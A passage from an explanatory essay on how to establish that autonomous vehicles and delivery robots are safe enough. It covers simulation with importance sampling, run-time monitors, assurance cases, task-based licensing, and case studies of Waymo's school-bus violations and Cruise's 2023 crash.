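Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, though that rate includes freeways and country roads. With so few expected, counting or excluding a single death makes a large difference. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of all deaths regardless of fault would include him.

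The record also applies only to the places where the cars have driven. Suppose the delivery robot injures someone once in a million deliveries on clear pavements and once in 10,000 in snow. If 1% of deliveries take place in snow, it injures about two people per million deliveries. In a city where the share is 20%, the same robot injures about 21. Waymo's record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow, because the cities it covers get little or none. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons that September because the cars had driven too few miles there, and added it once the mileage had grown. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

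New kinds of road raise the same problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven relatively little on freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle regulator ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026, after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets were little help in judging the risk from freeway construction zones.

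Strictly speaking, each new version of the software is a different system. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, argue that every build of the hardware and software would need billions of varied miles of testing. If a test exposed a fault, engineers would have to change the build to fix it and then start testing again. Waymo instead combines the miles from all its versions, because smaller samples would make the comparison less precise.

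How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a new version drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, so testers could soon tell if the version was no better than they are. But human drivers would have only about four serious-injury crashes and, at the 2013 rate, 0.2 deaths. A version twice as likely as a human driver to kill someone would probably be replaced before it killed anyone.

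Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a good average can hide one bad combination. In Austin, its cars repeatedly drove past buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo changed the software so that it would no longer prioritize getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. The two rules are compatible on most streets but conflict beside a school bus. A crash count also leaves out cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone, even if a child has just crossed.

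Waymo installed the new software in November 2025. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, five of them after the company had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB is investigating further incidents from January 2026. A targeted test with a stopped bus would have revealed the fault in far fewer miles than a comparison of crash rates.

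### Making rare failures common in a simulator

Most simulated deliveries are uneventful, so a team estimating a rare failure rate wastes nearly all its computing time. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting the estimate for the change.

Suppose a child runs out in front of the robot in one delivery out of 100,000, and the robot hits one in every hundred of those children. The true rate is one collision in 10 million deliveries. An ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to produce 100 collisions. If the child runs out in every simulated delivery instead, 10,000 runs are enough. The team then divides the result by 100,000:

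(100 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in 10,000,000

In practice, testers make many events more common by different amounts. They then multiply each run's result by the real probability of its circumstances and divide by the probability of those circumstances in the simulator. A collision in circumstances that are a thousand times more common in the simulator than in reality counts as a thousandth of a collision.

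*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2017) shortens testing by making dangerous cut-ins more common in simulation. The method starts with records of how drivers in a University of Michigan road study changed lanes in front of other cars. A program searches for the changes to those statistics that would produce dangerous cut-ins most efficiently, and the results are then corrected for those changes. On average, a simulated mile contained as many challenging situations as 2,000 to 20,000 ordinary miles. At that rate, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to between about 14,000 and 138,000.

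The saving applies only to the kind of danger the researchers modelled. They studied collisions after another car cuts in, and they represented the automated car with a mathematical model. A simulator without illuminated advertisements would never reproduce the Tallinn accident, however efficient its search.

Errors in the simulator also cause errors in the result. If the real robot hits five in every hundred of the children, because its camera detects dark coats less reliably than the simulated one does, the true rate is five times the estimate. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. To find the error, the team has to compare the simulator with real tests, for example by moving a dummy in a dark coat in front of the real robot and checking whether the simulated robot responds the same way.

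Waymo researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These are good results for the ways people crash, but they are less informative about failures that a human driver would be unlikely to have, such as mistaking an advertisement for a signal.

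### How often each case occurs

The answer depends directly on how often a child runs out, which the example assumed was once in 100,000 deliveries. If the real frequency is once in 10,000, the robot hits ten times as many children as the team calculated.

Sparrow and colleagues object that testers probably don't know such frequencies. This objection is serious for simulations and for any test plan in which somebody chooses the proportions. It applies less to a record from real streets, where cases occur at their true frequency whether or not anyone knows it, but such a record exists only after release.

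Fleets can now supply many of the missing numbers. Waymo publishes how its miles are distributed across small areas of each city. It also says its fleet is large enough to regularly encounter vehicles running red lights and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. So for common hazards, the objection is weaker than it was in 2018.

The frequency of a rare situation is hard to estimate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a frequency to within 20% takes about 96 occurrences, so a delivery company would need about 96 million deliveries for a situation that arises once in a million. If the company has never seen a particular situation in 10 million deliveries, then by the rule of three it can conclude only that the frequency is probably below 3 in 10 million. If its robot injured someone every time that situation arose, the situation could still cause up to 0.3 injuries per million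 deliveries, nearly a third of the total allowed if the limit is one per million.

The robot can also change the frequencies. Once children learn that it always stops, some may jump out in front of it for fun, and a count from its first month would then be too low. The company would have to keep counting as long as the robots were in service.

Sparrow and colleagues point out that engineers have long accepted some systems without statistical proof. The US military fields equipment containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in 10 million, although testing could not feasibly confirm such figures. The researchers propose building a similar argument for autonomous systems from all the available evidence. But engineers can base much of the analysis of explosives on well-understood physics, and they have no comparable theory of when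 a robot will fail to recognise a child.

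## Asking less of the breakdown: restricted conditions, run-time monitors and monitoring in service

The delivery robot's designers can also use a less complete breakdown of the safety requirement. They can keep the robot out of difficult conditions, add a simple device that overrides its main software in an emergency, list the remaining doubts for someone else to judge, and correct the requirements once the robots are on the street.

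### Keeping the robot out of the snow

The quickest saving comes from shrinking the operational design domain. If the company bars snow, fog and night, two of the four kinds of weather and two of the three levels of light remain. The robot's table of 92,160 combinations shrinks to:

92,160 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 30,720

The restriction removes test cases, but the company also loses business. Tallinn has about six hours of daylight in late December, so a robot that operated only in daylight could deliver lunch there but not dinner.

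A ban can also remove cases that nobody has thought of. Starship blamed the Tallinn accident partly on night-time lighting. A company that had barred night-time operation for another reason, such as poor camera images, would probably have avoided that accident without considering illuminated advertisements.

But the robot now has to recognise when it has left its domain. Suppose fog comes down during one delivery in 200, the robot fails to notice it one time in 20, and a robot that carries on through fog injures someone once in 1,000 deliveries. The rate of injuries in unnoticed fog is then:

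1/200 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 4,000,000

That is a quarter of the total if the limit is one injury per million deliveries. Without a fog detector, the rate would be 1 in 200,000, five times the limit. Even a mediocre detector is therefore very useful, but its errors still account for a significant part of the allowed risk.

A robot that detects fog is still in the fog, perhaps a kilometre from its depot. The designers no longer have to show that it can deliver in fog, only that it can wait somewhere harmless or return slowly to the depot. This requirement is easier to meet, but they still have to test it in fog.

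Specifying the domain is difficult too. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) warn in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that a domain specification may not capture every possible scenario. For example, a ban on operating in snow doesn't settle whether the robot may go out on a dry day when yesterday's snow is still on the pavement.

Waymo's response to a flooding incident shows how a restriction works. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web reports that it was swept into a creek. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and weather where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. It had not yet developed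 a permanent remedy.

The restriction failed in Atlanta the following month. The streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood warning, so the cars were already out. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. One passenger said her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety.

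Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it developed software to recognise closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's June letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). By November its cars were on California's freeways and having trouble with construction zones again, so the state ordered them off. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reports that more recalls followed. A restriction postpones a hard requirement, but a company that wants to expand eventually has to meet it.

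### A simple device that can overrule the planner

Inside its domain, the robot still depends on planning software that nobody can check in every combination. A run-time monitor is a simpler component that watches the system in use and takes over when it is about to break a safety limit. Simplex is a well-known version. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) suggests it for software that engineers can't verify before release.

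The design has a planner that normally drives, a fallback action, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still work. Braking takes time, so switching when the robot is about to touch someone would be too late.

Take the cycle-lane robot at its top speed of 5 metres per second on dry ground, with full braking as the fallback. Suppose the monitor checks the path every tenth of a second, and the brakes act a tenth of a second after its order. If the monitor leaves the planner in control until the next check, the robot travels 0.5 metres before that check, another 0.5 metres before the brakes act, and 2.5 metres while braking:

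0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.5 metres

The rule for a stationary obstacle is therefore to leave the planner in control while the path is clear for at least 3.5 metres, and otherwise to brake. A real monitor would add a margin and use a longer distance for people walking towards the robot. It also needs a rule for returning control to the planner, such as waiting until the robot has stopped and the path has been clear for two seconds. Without such a rule, control might switch back and forth several times a second.

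Engineers can check this rule thoroughly even if they can't check the planner. If the monitor uses a laser scanner that reports anything solid in the path, the kind of road user, the signal and the operator link no longer affect its output. That divides the 30,720 combinations by 40, leaving 768. The team would still have to confirm that the scanner detects a toddler as reliably as a lorry.

Such a monitor could have helped in Tempe, because a device that brakes for any solid object doesn't need to classify the object. Uber had Volvo's emergency braking available, but had no switching logic to combine it with Uber's own system.

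The monitor also has to avoid stopping the robot needlessly. On ice, the 3.5 metres become 13.5. If the monitor can't distinguish ice from dry ground, its designers must either use 13.5 metres everywhere, and interrupt the planner even when its plan is safe, or accept that the monitor will sometimes brake too late on ice.

A monitor also protects people only from the dangers its rule covers. In Tallinn the danger came from the side, so a monitor that checked for obstacles ahead would probably have let the robot proceed. In a set of model safety arguments for the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For the robot, these might detect fog, a dirty lens and too little room to stop. Each additional guard covers more dangers but adds rules that can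 conflict.

Tate and colleagues point out that engineers must verify the monitor and the switching logic as well. They cite the Boeing 787 as a warning. Its developers took a test for misaligned packets of transponder data and built it into the aircraft's software, so that the software could correct the packets in flight. But they set no standard for how well the correction should work and didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the software took to recover. The robot's makers could make the same mistake if they counted only collisions, because a monitor that intervenes on every street may prevent every collision even if the planner is very poor.

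### Why pulling up works for aircraft

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, perhaps after losing consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

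Its developers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Because of the second, the system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a device that kept interrupting them.

The problem suits a monitor unusually well. Mountains don't move, so the computer can store their heights in advance, and the sky above the aircraft is nearly always empty. The same manoeuvre therefore works over desert or forest, by day or night, provided the aircraft has enough speed to climb and the map is accurate.

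The robot has no safe fallback comparable to empty sky for an aircraft, since even stopping can be dangerous on a crossing. A monitor can guarantee safety only if a safe action is available whenever it may have to take over.

### The car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's recall report to NHTSA describes what happened next, as do the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which Cruise hired to investigate.

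The taxi braked hard but still hit the woman, then stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic after a collision it treated as minor, so it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped for good. She was seriously injured. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

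Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here it was unsafe because a person was under the taxi and the software had lost track of her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash.

A Waymo car responded differently in January 2026, when it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the kerb only after a remote worker called the emergency services and gave it directions. The child had minor injuries. Staying put is safer for anyone who might be under the car, but on a fast road at night it could cause a second collision.

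Designers therefore need more than one fallback and a way to choose between them. The delivery robot might stop if it is on a pavement, turn back if it has just left the kerb, and continue if it is nearly across the road. This choice depends on fewer facts than planning a whole delivery, so a team could test it much more thoroughly. But it brings back some of the combinations the monitor was meant to remove, and the robot may have to choose just after its sensors or software have failed.

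### Putting the remaining doubts in writing

Even with a smaller domain and a monitor, the designers can't prove that the robot will harm no one. They can explain why they think it is safe enough in an assurance case, as Waymo does before each release. Many regulated industries require one, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want the case to include "defeaters", which are recorded reasons why a claim might not hold. Part of a case for the delivery robot might look like this, with invented figures:

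| Claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops delivering when fog comes down | 400 trials in a fog chamber | Fog on a street may be patchier |
| The monitor brakes in time for anything in the path | A proof of the rule, and 2,000 runs with dummies | The proof assumes that the brakes are in good condition |
| A safe fallback exists everywhere on the approved routes | A survey of each route on foot | Roadworks may change a route after the survey |
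| The robot injures at most one person per million deliveries | Simulations, and 200,000 trial deliveries without an injury | By the rule of three, the trials support a limit of only 15 per million |

Each of these doubts weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues call them undercutting defeaters. A fog trial in which the robot carried on delivering would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence that the first claim is wrong. The team would then have to change the robot or weaken the claim.

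Someone must also justify the step from the four claims to the conclusion that the robot is safe enough. Bloomfield and colleagues require a "side claim" that states why the parts are sufficient. Engineers face the same question in flow-down. Writing an assurance case does not settle the question, but it puts the engineers' answer in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it. For example, a reviewer might notice that none of the claims in the table above concerns a bus that brakes for the robot.

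Nobody has a good way to turn all these doubts into a single number. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence "very much a research topic" and expect that engineers will often rely on judgement. They also list personal bias as a possible source of doubt, since the people who write the case usually want the product approved. One remedy is to have someone write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

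### What standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around such a case. It lists the topics a case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark for driving. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a wider move towards standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them.

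This flexibility suits a technology for which nobody can specify the right tests in advance, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. Two companies could both conform with very different evidence. The lists of topics help a team learn from hazards others have already found, but they can't include hazards no one has noticed.

UL 4600 also asks companies to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim after release. If the robot's safety case assumed that the monitor would intervene once in 1,000 deliveries, and it intervened once in 50, the company would know that its argument was wrong even if no one had been hurt.

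The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. To show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, manufacturers must present a safety case, have their safety management audited, and monitor and report what happens in service. Authorities also test the vehicles, but the tests are only part of the evidence.

The rules have two legal forms. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is for countries such as the United States and China, which have to write the rules into their own law before the rules become binding. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, so federal oversight depends heavily on what goes wrong on the road.

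### A licence for each task

Tate and colleagues propose that authorities license autonomous systems much as they license people. A driving licence covers certain vehicles, and driving a bus or a motorcycle requires a separate one. The authority decides whether the applicant's age, training, road test and record are enough evidence for the purpose, without requiring proof that the applicant will never crash.

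One example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble in high winds, particularly near trees, buildings and power lines. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later it could get one for stronger winds over flat ground, and another for light winds among obstacles. Even with all three, it would need a separate licence to fly among obstacles in strong winds, because the wind pushes the drone off course and also makes it misjudge its speed, which matters most near obstacles.

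A delivery company could do the same, starting with dry pavements, then adding either crossings or rain, and allowing both together only after further tests. Each licence would need a shorter argument than a general licence would, and the company could earn money and collect evidence from the robots in the meantime.

Tate and colleagues suggest judging the tests with a "normative oracle", an independent standard for scoring what the system does. The standard doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. They point out that choosing a good path across rough ground is difficult, but anyone can tell afterwards that getting stuck was a bad outcome. Testers can therefore use a high-level requirement directly, without first working out the right behaviour for every combination.

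However, the comparison with human drivers has a weakness. A road test lasts less than an hour and covers few combinations. Examiners can rely on it because people who drive competently on one street usually cope on the next, and they already have years of experience with people, weather and solid objects. An examiner can't assume either of a robot's camera software.

A licence can also become out of date. Tate and colleagues warn that a change to the requirements may invalidate the arguments behind earlier approvals, so that engineers have to both change the design and license it again. They expect that testing may never end for systems that keep learning. They also found little guidance on how to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system.

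The idea has spread, possibly through the proposal's influence. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends task-based certification, along with run-time monitors and assurance cases.

### A rule that everyone knew

Monitoring a fleet in service may reveal circumstances that the designers left out, and engineers can then add or correct a requirement. They therefore don't have to foresee everything, but people on the street bear the risk until the correction works. Waymo's record with school buses shows how long that can take, even when the requirement is clear.

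Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Engineers didn't have to work out what would be reasonable, and Waymo's cars were already programmed to stop. The trouble came from the conflicting rule against getting in other vehicles' way.

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the two rules coexisted without this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release left both rules unchanged but altered how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past to get out of the way. An engineer who tested only the new predictions might have had no reason to check how the cars behaved at a bus stop.

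Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove past a school bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media reports of another case (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then the cars had received 12 citations for the fault but had hit no one because of it.

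Waymo filed a recall in December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The company thought its update was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reports that the districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides when children travel to and from school. Pausing rides at those times would have restricted the operational design domain and lost Waymo a few hours' business on school days. Like the ban on night deliveries, it would have prevented most of these violations whatever their cause.

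The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

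The November correction would have made no difference here. The car drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, not because of the rule about obstruction. A remote worker is often the last fallback when software is uncertain, but in this case the car was right to stop and the worker was wrong. To prevent a repeat, Waymo might have to change the question the worker is asked, what the worker can see, or the rule that one person's answer is enough.

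The NTSB's investigation also includes a case on 25 March, according to the radio station Talk1370. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had been adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes.

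The correction may still have reduced the violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school terms have passed since. If there had been 12 incidents before the correction and 20 after it, the monthly number would still have fallen from six to about two. The comparison also depends on the fleet's mileage. The evidence so far shows that the correction didn't end the violations, but not how much it reduced them.

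Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. If the improvement is real, it took at least four months after the November update.

It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo has maintained that they were better around school buses from the start. The safety engineer Philip Koopman disagrees, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he gives a rough estimate that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers break this law too, and five passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. But a robotaxi company can give every car the same instruction overnight, so human performance is a low standard for a rule this simple.

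Later in November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two faults, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and they had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. The second fault required a software correction similar to the one Waymo had made a year earlier so that its cars would stay stopped for a school bus.
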